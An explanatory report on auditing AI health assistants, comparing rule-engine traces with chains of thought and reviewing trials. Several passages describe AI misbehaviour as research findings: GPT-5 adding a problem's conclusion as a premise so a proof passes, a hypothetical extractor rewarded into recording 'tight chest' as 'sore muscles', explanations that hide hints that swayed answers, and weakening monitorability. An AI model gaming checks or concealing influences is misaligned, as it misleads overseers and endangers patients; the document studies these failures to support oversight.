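A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. This usually changes only the last digits of a probability. When two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one ranks higher, and all the text that follows may differ. The reply a patient receives can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. A fixed random seed does not prevent this, because it controls only the deliberate randomness, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains.

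The effect can be large in models that write long chains of thought. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran small models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. One reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across these combinations. Calculating with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones removed the variation on that test.

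Thinking Machines Lab also rewrote the calculations so that the batch size no longer affected the order of addition, and all 1,000 replies were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, this change increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes a method with less overhead, LLM-42, that enforces identical results only for the requests that need them. Both methods require control of the server, which a clinic using a vendor's hosted model doesn't have. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports that some leading models don't even accept a temperature setting. It recommends storing the model's output as an input to the rest of the program and reporting how often a rerun matches the stored output.

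A hybrid system suits this approach because the auditor can replay the decision exactly from the stored facts, then rerun the extraction many times to see how often it returns the same facts. The extracted values matter most in this check. *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (2026) cites earlier research which found that AI agents tended to call the same tools in the same order on repeated runs but pass them different values. A model might therefore call the rule engine every time but occasionally give it the wrong reading.

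Replaying a decision exactly does not explain it. Suppose a clinic runs its own copy of a language model, with the rounding problem fixed, and gets 22 units every time for readings of 152, 148 and 165. An auditor still can't tell from these replays what the model would do with 152, 148 and 69. If each reading can be any whole number from 40 to 400, there are about 47 million combinations of three readings, and patients can word each one in many ways. The "Low reading" rule covers every combination with a reading below 70. The model may also give a reason for its answer, but *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) warns that such a reason is only the agent's own account. The next section covers how far to trust it.

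### Keeping the version that made the decision

An auditor can replay a decision only if the system that made it still exists. A clinic that uses a hosted model should at least pin the version by requesting a dated model instead of whichever is newest. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) describes "chat-latest" as a name for a model that the company regularly replaces, and recommends other models for use in products. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released healthcare configurations that can search a dedicated index of medical sources. Such an index can change while the model stays the same, which is another reason to store the retrieved text.

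Vendors eventually retire pinned model versions. *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes a company table that lists a shutdown date of December 11, 2026 for the GPT-5 version dated August 7, 2025, about 16 months later. OpenAI sometimes sells continued access on dedicated capacity. At Anthropic, requests to a retired model fail, and customers get at least 60 days' notice, according to the company's *Model deprecations*. Anthropic has promised to preserve its models' weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), but this does not give a clinic access to them. If a patient complains two years after a conversation, nobody outside the vendor may be able to run the model involved. A clinic can keep its own copy of a rule engine or an open-weight model, though it also needs suitable hardware and software to run the model.

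A customer also has few ways to check that a pinned model has stayed the same. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) describe an inexpensive test that works with some services. They sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 hosted models from 10 providers and recorded the probabilities for the first token of each reply. Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes at seven providers, and none in the 19 models they tracked at OpenAI. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 were in open-weight models, which users might expect to be more stable.

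No provider confirmed a change, and the test cannot distinguish a new model from new server software, though either could alter a reply. Testing one model would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The service must report token probabilities, which only 23% of the reachable services on one large marketplace did.

A better-known example of a silent change is weaker evidence. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023 without a change of version, but Chauvin and colleagues point out that the researchers had compared openly different versions. *Test Before You Deploy* still recommends a sound remedy, which is to rerun a fixed set of tests before adopting an update and block the update if the results fall short.

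### Testing every case or a sample

Some decision tables are small enough to test completely. Suppose a diabetes service bases its advice on five glucose bands, on whether the patient has a new symptom, on whether they took all, some or none of their medicine, and on whether their plan uses tablets or insulin. The number of possible cases is

5 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 60

A clinician could write the right answer for each case in an afternoon, and a computer could compare all 60 with the program's answers in under a second after every edit. The test relies on the program treating every reading within a band alike, so the developer should also try the values on either side of each boundary, such as 69 and 70. Each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of cases, so ten more would bring it to 61,440, too many for a clinician to review, though a computer could still run them. The solver described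 earlier becomes more useful at that size.

Nobody can list every possible conversation, so testers have to take a sample. If a system fails in a proportion *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 independent ones is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the test leaves open with 95% confidence:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 / 3,000 = 0.1%

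Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule of 3/*n* to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. At a rate of 0.1%, a service would have about 100 failures in 100,000 conversations. The true number may be far lower, but the test can't rule out 100. Testers would need about 300,000 conversations without a failure to lower the limit to one in 100,000.

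The upper limit on the failure rate is much higher for rare kinds of conversation. If 2% of patients mention a low reading, a sample of 3,000 contains about 60 such conversations, and finding no failures among them only puts the limit for that kind at about 5%. The calculation also assumes that the conversations are independent and resemble real use. Thirty scripts with 100 rewordings each are not 3,000 independent tests, and invented patients may speak more clearly than real ones. If the reviewers catch only 80% of failures, the limit for the whole sample rises from 0.1% to 0.125%. Each new version of the model has to be tested on a new sample.

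| Evidence | What a clean result supports | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All 60 cases | The program gives the clinician's answer in every case | Wrong facts, or a mistake by the clinician |
| A solver's proof | One stated property holds for all values | Wrong facts, or a property that nobody stated |
| 3,000 sampled conversations | The failure rate is probably below 0.1% in similar conversations | Rare situations, or a change of model |
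| Past cases, rerun after an edit | Those cases still get the right result | Cases of a new kind |

A hybrid system needs both complete tests and samples, because testing all 60 cases doesn't check whether the extraction puts a patient in the right one. Samples of extraction are easier to review than samples of free replies, since a reviewer can decide whether the patient said 65 more easily than whether a paragraph of advice was safe.

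Stored facts also make new rules easier to test. A rule that is too broad will cause false alarms even if the extraction is unchanged, so Jagga and colleagues go too far when they write that clinicians can add rules without causing regressions, meaning new errors in cases that used to work. But the clinic can run the new rule on the facts from thousands of past messages and list every decision that changes, without using the language model. ClinGuard's design requires similar tests. Before a rule can block anything, it must pass cases where it should apply, cases where it should not, and cases where the facts are too uncertain to tell. After every change, the program reruns these along with a store of past cases, and a named person has to approve any action that the old rules would have blocked.

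### The privacy cost of a full record

The record used to settle the insulin complaint contains the patient's voice, glucose readings and medicines, and perhaps remarks about relatives who never agreed to be recorded. Ojewale and colleagues recommend storing as little personal content as possible, preferring data about an event over its full text, and logging who views the records. But if the clinic had kept only the transcript, without the audio, the auditor would have found "165" and might have concluded that the patient misspoke.

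Replacing sensitive values with hashes has limited benefit. A hash can show that a stored recording is unaltered, but nobody can recover the recording from it. A plain hash of a glucose reading doesn't hide the number, because anyone can hash all 361 whole-number readings from 40 to 400 and find the match.

With a hybrid system, a clinic could delete the audio after three months unless somebody complains, and keep the extracted facts and the rule trace for years, subject to any legal minimum. An auditor could still replay the decision but could no longer check what the patient said. This is harder with an end-to-end system because the whole conversation is the input to the decision. Removing a name or a remark about a relative changes that input, so the model may respond differently.

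Privacy also limits who can do the checking. Noora Health's agreements with government partners forbid it to send patient data to commercial labelling companies, so two of its own clinicians labelled all 769 messages used to develop and test TRACE. When a clinic withholds something from an outside auditor, it should mark the item as withheld in the record. Otherwise the auditor cannot tell whether the clinic is protecting the item or the system never recorded it.

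## Comparing a rule trace with a model's chain of thought

Replaying a decision can confirm that a system would make it again, but not why. For that, the overseer of a hybrid system can read the rule trace, and the overseer of an end-to-end system can read the chain of thought. The usual argument for an explicit reasoning layer has three premises:

1. An overseer needs to know what produced a decision, because the decision alone is not enough.
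2. A rule trace records what produced it.
3. A chain of thought may not.

*Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (2022) makes an early version of the argument that a system whose computations follow the rules of logic can supply a trace of its assumptions and steps, which users can check for mistakes and use to judge whether the conclusion is justified. Each of these claims is largely true but has exceptions that matter in a clinic.

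### When the decision alone is not enough

Checking only the final result can miss bad decisions made along the way. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) examined AI systems' decisions during hospital stays. Of the stays that ended with an acceptable diagnosis, 55.2% included at least one decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm, and 24.8% included one that was clinically unacceptable. GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of stays, but 35.2% of those stays included a potentially unsafe decision. Such decisions were most common at the last check before discharge, where they made up 29.0% of decisions, compared with 23.0% at admission.

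These figures are a good reason to record every decision, which a plain log can do, but they don't show that an overseer also has to read the reasoning. An auditor can often find the cause of a decision without it, by changing one fact and running the system again. If a service has only 60 possible cases, the auditor can test them all. An account of the reasoning is more useful when such experiments are impossible, perhaps because the vendor has retired the model, or too slow, because someone has only seconds to decide whether to send a reply.

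### What a rule trace is faithful to

An account of reasoning is faithful to the extent that it reports what produced the output. A rule trace meets this standard because the engine writes it while making the decision. If the trace shows that a mean of 153.3 exceeded 130, the program compared those two numbers, unless the logging code has a bug.

Pan and colleagues note that this guarantee holds for Logic-LM, their system that translates problems for a solver, only if the model formulates the problem correctly. In a healthcare dialogue system, the formulation is the set of extracted facts. The trace starts after extraction, so it doesn't show why the model stored "no chest pain" for a patient who complained of a tight chest. The opaque step is now the extraction rather than the decision, which is still an improvement because a single fact is easier to check than a whole decision.

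A language model can also write the rules that an engine then runs. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes Faithful CoT, a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a model turns a question into a program, for example in Python, and a solver runs the program to get the answer. The answer has to follow from the written steps because nothing else produces it. For the insulin patient with readings of 152, 148 and 160, the model might write these two steps:

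mean = (152 + 148 + 160) / 3

if mean > 130, new dose = 20 + 2

The solver would return 22 units. But the model supplied the threshold and the increase as well as the readings. If the model had written "20 + 4", the solver would have returned 24 units, and the steps would have been just as faithful.

| Design | Source of the facts | Source of the rules | What produces the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
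| Rule engine with neural extraction | Model | Clinicians | Engine |
| Faithful CoT | Model | Model, afresh for each question | Solver |
| Ordinary chain of thought | Model | Model | Model, which may depart from its own text |

Faithful CoT requires an overseer to check new rules for every patient, whereas clinicians can check a hybrid system's rules once and then concentrate on each patient's facts.

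### Facts that fit a favoured answer

The extraction could be slanted as well as inaccurate. Suppose a developer trains the extracting model with a reward for every conversation that ends without a false alarm. The model could earn more reward by recording "tight chest" as "sore muscles", and each trace would show the engine correctly finding no emergency in the recorded facts. This could happen without any intent to deceive, as long as recording some facts led to the reward more often than recording others.

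*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tests for similar behaviour in logic problems. Two 2025 models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, translated 303 problems into formal premises and tried to prove the conclusions in the proof-checking language Lean. Lean checks that a conclusion follows from the premises, but not that the premises match the original problem.

The team found no systematic cheating when a model did all the work in one pass. In one test, they told the models to prove each conclusion true and, in a separate run, to prove it false. A faithful translation should allow at most one of these proofs. Both proofs succeeded for 7 to 11 of the 203 problems from the FOLIO set, depending on the model and the instructions. Most of these problems contained contradictions or wrong labels, and 0 to 4 cases remained after the team removed those.

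The results were worse when a model had to set the premises before starting the proof. In three runs through the problems, GPT-5 added premises 107 times. In 59 of the 105 additions the team analysed, it had added the conclusion as a premise. GPT-5 tended to add premises after failing to find a proof without them. A program can catch these additions by comparing the premises before and after the proof attempt. DeepSeek-R1 hardly ever changed its premises, but it sometimes mistranslated them at the start and then reasoned consistently from the mistake. The automatic checks could not detect these mistranslations.

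A healthcare dialogue system should lock the extracted facts before the rule engine runs. Its developers should avoid training the extracting model on the final decision and should keep the rules out of its prompt. They can test whether the rules affect the extraction by stating in the prompt that a different set of rules will use the facts. If "tight chest" then becomes "sore muscles", the extraction depends on more than what the patient said.

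### How to test a chain of thought

Nobody can directly compare a chain of thought with the billions of calculations behind an answer. Instead, researchers edit a fact in the question, insert a hint, or alter the reasoning text, and see what else changes.

Editing a fact shows whether the decision depends on it, but an unchanged decision is hard to interpret. The insulin engine illustrates the problem, because its trace leaves no doubt that it uses every reading. If a tester changes the third reading from 160 to 140, the mean falls from 153.3 to 146.7. This is still above 130, so the dose still rises to 22 units. A tester who looked only at the dose might conclude that the engine had ignored the reading. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, therefore check the reasoning text as well as the answer, which gives four possible outcomes:

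| Reasoning text after the edit | Answer | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Contains the new fact | Changes | The model took in the fact, and the fact mattered |
| Contains the new fact | Stays the same | The model took in the fact, but it was not decisive |
| Omits the new fact | Changes | Something outside the text affected the answer |
| Omits the new fact | Stays the same | The model may not have taken in the fact at all |

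In the hint test, the tester adds a suggestion such as "The correct answer is option B" and selects the questions on which the model switches to B. The score is the share of those questions where the chain of thought mentions the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses this score but argues that a chain can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a colleague's guess may lead a doctor to look again at a diagnosis, find good reasons for it, and report only those reasons. An auditor would still want to know about the guess. Patients also give hints, such as "my sister says it's only heartburn". If such a remark changed the advice, a chain that leaves it out is misleading.

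A rule trace does not remove this problem. If the engine has no field for the sister's opinion, the opinion cannot affect it directly, but it may lead the model to record heartburn instead of chest pain. Developers of hybrid systems should run the hint test on the extraction and check that the fields stay the same with and without the remark.

Researchers test a model's reasoning text by cutting it short, adding a mistake or rewording it, then having the model answer from the altered version. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have needed the original text. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) points out that genuine but redundant reasoning would give the same result. For example, a patient might have three signs that each justify calling an ambulance, so removing any one of them from the reasoning would not change the answer.

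In 2023, Turpin and colleagues and Lanham and colleagues ran early tests of whether a model's chain of thought faithfully reflects how it reaches its answer. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) reports that when Turpin's team biased models towards wrong answers, accuracy could fall significantly, and the models often wrote explanations that rationalised those answers. Lanham's team altered the reasoning of Claude models and found that the reasoning's influence on the answer varied widely, and that larger models tended to be less faithful. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues tested newer models that reason at length before they answer. *MamaReason* (2026), a study of clinical language models, cites both Turpin's and Chen's teams as showing that explanations can omit influences on the answer.

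### Tests on medical questions

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) gave three commercial models wrong hints on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

| Model | Fall in accuracy | Chose the wrong answer in the hint | Explanation referred to the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 65 points | 74% | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 69 points | 80% | 51% |
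| Gemini Pro 2.5 | 74 points | 85% | Almost never |

Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time, but Claude still followed it. The hints were unusually blunt, and an auditor could see them in the stored conversation. A subtler influence, the position of the correct answer in earlier examples, had little effect on any of the three models.

The same team had each model list up to five reasoning steps, with a quotation from the question for each. They then blanked out one quoted passage at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. Redundancy alone is unlikely to explain so low a figure, because 10% would be compatible with as many as ten separate routes to the answer under the formula in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, but these explanations had at most five steps.

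Blanking out a passage also corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it spoiled right ones, which Afolabi and colleagues take as a likely sign of unfaithful reasoning. But ChatGPT-5 had answered only eight questions wrongly, so the correction rate is very uncertain. The study could also test only the steps in ChatGPT-5's reply, not the reasoning text it can produce beforehand, which OpenAI does not release.

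*MedOmni-45°* (Ji, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, on 1,804 medical questions with seven kinds of hint, such as a user's suggestion or a supposed clinical guideline. It reports a trade-off between accuracy and safety in all seven models. Its faithfulness score is hard to interpret because the published formula gives the share of all questions with hints on which a model both switches its answer and refers to the hint. A model that ignored every hint would therefore score zero. A model that switched on 10% of questions and referred to the hint each time it switched would score 0.10, while one that switched on 60% and referred to the hint in half of those cases would score 0.30, although it was easier to mislead and less open about it.

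Xu and colleagues ran a much larger test, with about 364,000 generated answers from 14 models. In one example, they changed "acute" to "chronic" in a question about preventing mountain sickness. The small model Llama 3.1 8B still reasoned about acute mountain sickness and gave the same drug as before. Averaged over the 11 models whose reasoning the team could read, 72.9% of such edits changed neither the reasoning nor the answer. Of the two models in this group that developers had trained specifically to reason, DeepSeek-R1-Distill did better than average (51%) and HuatuoGPT-o1 did worse (80%).

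The 72.9% is not the share of cases in which the reasoning was unfaithful. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so the models usually had no need to change it. If a model missed the edit, its reasoning may still have accurately described how it reached its answer. In the mountain sickness example, comparing the reasoning with the question would show that the model had answered about the wrong condition.

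Other results from the same study suggest more strongly that the written reasoning had little effect on the answers. Corrupting the reasoning left accuracy almost unchanged, and the models were no less accurate when they answered without writing any steps. In both reasoning models, the answer stayed the same after at least one of three cuts to the text 93% of the time. The mildest cut kept three-quarters of the steps, which may already have included the answer, so this figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The open models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, so the percentages may not apply to the best current models.

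Reasoning that looks safe may still precede an unsafe answer. *BEAVER* (2025) tested two open reasoning models on ten prompts for each task. When the chain of thought included a decision to refuse a toxic request, the answer had a high risk of being toxic only 5.8% of the time for one model and 3.0% for the other. In programming tasks, the answer often differed from the model's draft. When the draft code was secure, the answer had a high risk of a security flaw 22% of the time for one model and 49% for the other. A health service could run a similar check by comparing the dose at the end of the reasoning with the dose in the reply.

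### What a chain can show and a trace cannot

A rule trace contains only facts and rules that somebody anticipated. Suppose a patient reports a glucose reading of 165 and adds, "I'd just been peeling an orange." Sugar on the fingers can make a fingertip reading falsely high, but the insulin table has no field for this information, so the trace would show three valid readings and an increase in the dose. A model's chain of thought might contain the sentence "The reading may be unreliable because of fruit juice on the skin", which would help an overseer even if the reasoning were incomplete or the model then ignored the doubt.

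Faithfulness differs from monitorability, which is how well an overseer can predict or detect relevant behaviour from what a system shows. A chain of thought that omits several influences can still contain the warning an overseer needs. Conversely, *Lie to Me* cites research in which models appeared faithful but remained hard to monitor because their reasoning left out key factors.

A chain of thought is most informative when the model cannot do the task without it. In Xu and colleagues' test, the models answered medical exam questions just as well without written steps. A model might need written steps to keep track of intermediate results if it had to reconcile two weeks of glucose readings with a changing insulin plan. The text would then have to contain at least some of what determined the answer. A developer can check whether a model needs the text by comparing its accuracy with and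 without written reasoning. If the accuracy is the same, a clinic has little reason to treat the text as a record of how the model reached its answer.

In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues propose three types of test for what an overseer can learn from a model's chain of thought. An intervention test changes the input and checks whether the chain reveals the effect. A process test looks in the chain for the steps that led to the answer. An outcome-property test checks whether the chain reveals some feature of the output, such as a harmful flaw. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading the chains can catch misbehaviour far more effectively than watching only actions and outputs.

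It is uncertain whether models' reasoning will stay readable enough to monitor. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes readable reasoning as a promising but possibly fragile opportunity, and recommends using it alongside other safety methods. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) studies two indirect measures of how hard a model is to monitor: how well it solves problems without writing out its reasoning, and how far it can control what its reasoning text contains. Better pretraining and some architectural changes improved reasoning without text. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model with rewards, and training on model-generated data could increase control over the text. Wang and colleagues call the measures imperfect but expect more intelligent models to be harder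 to monitor through their reasoning.

*Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's documentation for its Astra model, which reports that the model's reasoning contains less evidence of misbehaviour than the reasoning of earlier models. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

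Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model for reasoning that is informative about its output. The method improved monitorability in all three test models whose reasoning the team had deliberately made less informative. It also helped monitors predict unsafe replies from models that the team had not altered in this way. It needs no labelled examples, and it uses no monitor during training, which lowers the risk that the model learns to satisfy a particular monitor.

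A clinic may not be able to read a model's full chain of thought. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI gave customers only summaries of its models' reasoning in May 2026, and some Anthropic models omitted the reasoning by default. A summary is also generated text, and it may leave out the doubt an auditor is looking for. If the clinic runs its own rule engine, no vendor can withhold the rule trace.

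### Whether people notice the errors

Even a faithful account is useful only if readers notice its mistakes. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI, and the other three saw different kinds of GPT-4 output.

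| GPT-4 output | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI (95% CI) | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists who accepted a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | +5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 75% | 25.0–30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses, with short reasons | +2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 65% for its first choice | 63.3–80.0% |
| One diagnosis, with step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 80% | 30.4% |

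The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning did best. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that this reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors, but the last column gives little support for that. Radiologists accepted a wrong diagnosis about as often with the reasoning as with the bare diagnosis. Whether GPT-4's explanation was correct also made little difference, which suggests many of them did not check the steps closely.

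Some of the benefit may have come from better diagnoses, since GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. An analysis that adjusted for correct diagnoses and explanations still favoured the reasoning. But in cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect. The step-by-step group included only four wrong diagnoses, too few to establish whether reading the reasoning helps people catch errors.

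Patients are probably less able than radiologists to catch errors. Afolabi and colleagues had five physicians and ten laypeople rate three models' answers to 30 medical questions from an online forum. The physicians found clear differences and rated ChatGPT's answers the most accurate and the least likely to cause harm, but the laypeople rated all three models about equally. Laypeople also tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when the physicians rated those answers as more accurate and complete. This is another reason to have patients confirm facts rather than judge the conclusion.

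Neither study tested a rule trace. Checking a trace is a more definite task than checking an explanation, since each fact in the trace either matches the patient's words or doesn't. A tired reviewer may still approve a wrong trace that looks normal, as the trace of the misheard glucose reading would. A clinic can measure how often this happens by planting wrong facts in test records and counting how many its reviewers miss.

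A program can also search thousands of rule traces for every case in which a particular rule applied, so reviewers can avoid the one-by-one reading that Noora Health's staff found impractical.

### Which evidence answers which question

The two kinds of evidence differ in which of the four audit questions they help with.

| Audit question | Rule trace | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Lists the facts and rules the engine used, but not what the patient said | May contain details and doubts that no field covers |
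| What caused it? | Identifies the rule and facts behind the decision, but not the cause of a wrong fact | Suggests causes that an auditor can test |
| Would it happen again? | Yes for the same facts and rules; the extraction needs repeated runs | Gives little indication |
| What change would have altered it? | An auditor can calculate this by editing the facts | Suggests changes, which only new runs can confirm |

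A single chain of thought is especially weak evidence of whether a model would make the same decision again. *Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (2026) found that models reasoned inconsistently about clinically similar cases. An auditor who reads sensible reasoning about one patient with chest pain cannot assume that the model reasoned similarly about the next.

### Disagreement as an alarm

A hybrid system can collect both kinds of evidence and compare them. While the engine decides, a separate language model reads the conversation, writes out its reasoning and reaches its own decision. The program then raises an alarm if the two decisions differ, if a value in the reasoning differs from the stored fact, or if the reasoning includes a doubt that no rule covers. The patient who had been peeling an orange might trigger an alarm for the last reason.

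Two of the logic problems in Kim and colleagues' study show how reasoning text can expose a fault in a formal result. One conclusion concerned "a design by Max". DeepSeek-R1 translated this as a design that Max adores, and its reasoning text included that interpretation. The answer reached in the reasoning text was "uncertain", but the model's final answer was "true", and the correct answer was "false". In the other problem, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning text contained a remark that one reading of a premise made the theorem trivial. The model then used that reading, and the resulting proof passed the checker. On the same problem, GPT-5 kept the correct reading but added the conclusion as a premise, then answered "uncertain" even though its proof had also passed. A program could have flagged the "Max" case and GPT-5's case by checking whether each model's conclusions agreed. Flagging DeepSeek-R1's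 trivial proof would have required somebody to understand the remark. A language model that Kim and colleagues used as a judge missed the change from "by" to "adores", so another model may not be a reliable reader of reasoning text.

The amount of review work the alarm creates depends on how often the separate model is wrong. Suppose the engine makes a wrong decision in 20 of 1,000 conversations. The model's decision differs from the engine's in 15 of those 20 conversations and, mistakenly, in 5% of the 980 where the engine is correct, which is 49. Reviewers would then check 64 conversations instead of 1,000, and 15 of them, or about one in four, would contain a real error. They would miss the other 5 errors, where the model's decision matches the engine's.

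Agreement is therefore weak reassurance, especially if both worked from the same transcript. The separate model is more useful if it works from the audio and is not given the extracted facts. When it disagrees, it should not be able to change the decision. The insulin program could leave the dose as it is and alert the clinician, as it already does when a patient reports a new symptom.

The developer should also avoid training the separate model to agree with the engine. After such training, a drop in alarms might mean only that the model had learned to repeat the engine's mistakes.

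## Trials and comparisons of the different designs

A system that is easy to audit is a poor choice if it gives patients worse advice. Only a few studies have compared two designs with real users. Most measured accuracy, users' opinions or the quality of a therapy session rather than whether patients got better.

### Two assistants for people with heart failure

People with heart failure have to limit their salt. *Conversational Assistants to support Heart Failure Patients* (Tayal, Salunke and colleagues, 2025) gives the full results of the hospital study mentioned earlier, which compared two voice assistants that answered questions about salt in food. In the hybrid, a model based on T5 filled in fields such as the food, the cooking method and the weight. Rules then looked up the salt content in a US government database and scaled it to the portion, and a template supplied the reply. The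 other assistant was GPT-4, which could use the same database and was told to behave as much like the hybrid as possible. Twenty patients used both assistants in random order and asked each about the same foods.

| | Hybrid | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a salt value | 84% | 62% |
| Gave the correct value | 37% | 24% |
| Got the weight of the portion right | 29 of 85 | 59 of 64 |
| Average number of turns | 3.6 | 3.0 |
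| Average words per reply | 14.5 | 54.5 |
| Patients who preferred it | 11 | 9 |

Neither assistant was accurate enough to rely on. The hybrid was right more often mainly because it answered more often. If both percentages refer to the same questions, about 44% of the hybrid's values were correct, compared with 39% of GPT-4's. When the hybrid could not work out a portion's weight, it assumed 100 grams, which raised its completion rate. Patients who described portions in "forkfuls" or as "3 inches of bacon" might therefore have received the figure for 100 grams instead.

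The marking may also have favoured the hybrid. Tayal and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it matched the first database entry that fitted the description, and the hybrid also chose the first entry that fitted. GPT-4 could have picked another reasonable entry and been marked wrong.

The paper does not report a significance test for accuracy. Each assistant handled about 100 foods, so a gap of 13 percentage points would be borderline significant even if all the questions were independent, which they were not, because each patient asked several.

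Both models are now old. GPT-4, which dates from 2023, often failed to follow its instructions. Its average reply exceeded the 40-word limit, and 38.5% of its replies referred to the database although the prompt prohibited this. A current model would probably do better on both counts, but it would also improve the hybrid if it replaced T5, which caused most of the hybrid's trouble with weights. The 2026 version of the study, *Conversational Assistants to Support Patients with Heart Failure*, concludes that the two systems complement each other and recommends combining their strengths.

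The study also provides some evidence that the hybrid is easier to audit than GPT-4. The team could sort the hybrid's failures by cause, including 27 missed fields, nine wrongly identified foods and five mistakes in arithmetic. They could not do the same for GPT-4, because they did not know which data it had used or how it had calculated its answers. However, the team had developed the hybrid themselves, and an outside auditor might have found its failures harder to sort.

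In a smaller test in the same paper, the team ran the T5-based model with and without the rules on conversations generated from templates, and measured how often it got every field right. With 100 training examples, the rules raised this share from 55.6% to 73.1%. With 1,000, they raised it from 58.5% to 85.2%. Only the rules differed, so they must have caused the improvement. But no patients took part, and one of the fields was the salt value, which a small model can hardly be expected to calculate.

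### Limbic's cognitive layer

Limbic, a British company, makes AI for mental healthcare. Its "cognitive layer", also called the Limbic Layer, is software that sits between the user and a general-purpose language model. *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature Medicine*, reports a randomised trial of the layer. Each of the 227 participants had a live session of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which helps people examine and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. The therapist was a language model alone (GPT-4, Claude, Gemini or Llama 3), the same model with the layer, or a licensed human.

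Twenty-two clinicians then rated the transcripts without knowing who or what had conducted the session. On the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, a standard measure of skill in CBT, sessions with the layer scored 43% higher on average than those with a plain model. The clinicians preferred the layer's sessions 83% of the time on criteria that included structure and avoidance of harm. According to Limbic, the layer helped all four models equally and outscored the human therapists. The participants rated the AI and the humans about the same.

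The trial compared the same models with and without the layer, so it is good evidence that the layer raised the ratings, but it can't show which part of the layer did so. Well-organised CBT sessions score higher on the scale, and the layer guides each session through stages such as setting an agenda. A detailed prompt might have produced some of the same gain.

The 43% increase is also hard to interpret without the underlying scores. The scale runs to 66 points, and 40 is the usual threshold for competence. The increase could mean a rise from 28 to 40, or from 35 to 50. A good average can also include poor sessions. PsyPost's *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* describes a different chatbot that reached 40 points in only 30 of its 65 sessions, and its scores varied widely between conversations.

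The comparison with humans is weaker than the one between models. Emora Health's *An AI Outperformed Human Therapists in a Clinical Trial* reports that the human group consisted of six therapists and 26 sessions. The article gets the names of the study's authors wrong, so its count also needs checking. Limbic advertises that 74.3% of the AI sessions scored higher than the top 10% of human sessions. If there were only 26 human sessions, the top 10% would be two or three sessions. All the sessions took place by text, which is not how most therapists usually work.

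Limbic also analysed 19,674 conversations with 8,920 real users. Among those with the most exposure to the layer, 52% recovered, compared with 33% of those with less exposure. This correlation has an obvious alternative explanation. The layer does little during open conversation and most during structured therapy exercises, so the people with the most exposure also did the most exercises. They may have been more motivated or less ill to begin with. Some were also seeing a human therapist in the British health service.

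In another of Limbic's own trials, reported in *AI-enabled conversational agent increases engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy*, people randomly assigned to the company's app, Limbic Care, engaged more with their therapy material than people given digital workbooks. Over six weeks, though, the app was only as effective as the workbooks.

The study's lead authors work for Limbic, and the newsletter Therapist Brief argues that this increases the need for independent replication. The newsletter also notes that the study does not establish how clinical outcomes compare with those of standard therapy, or how long any improvement lasts.

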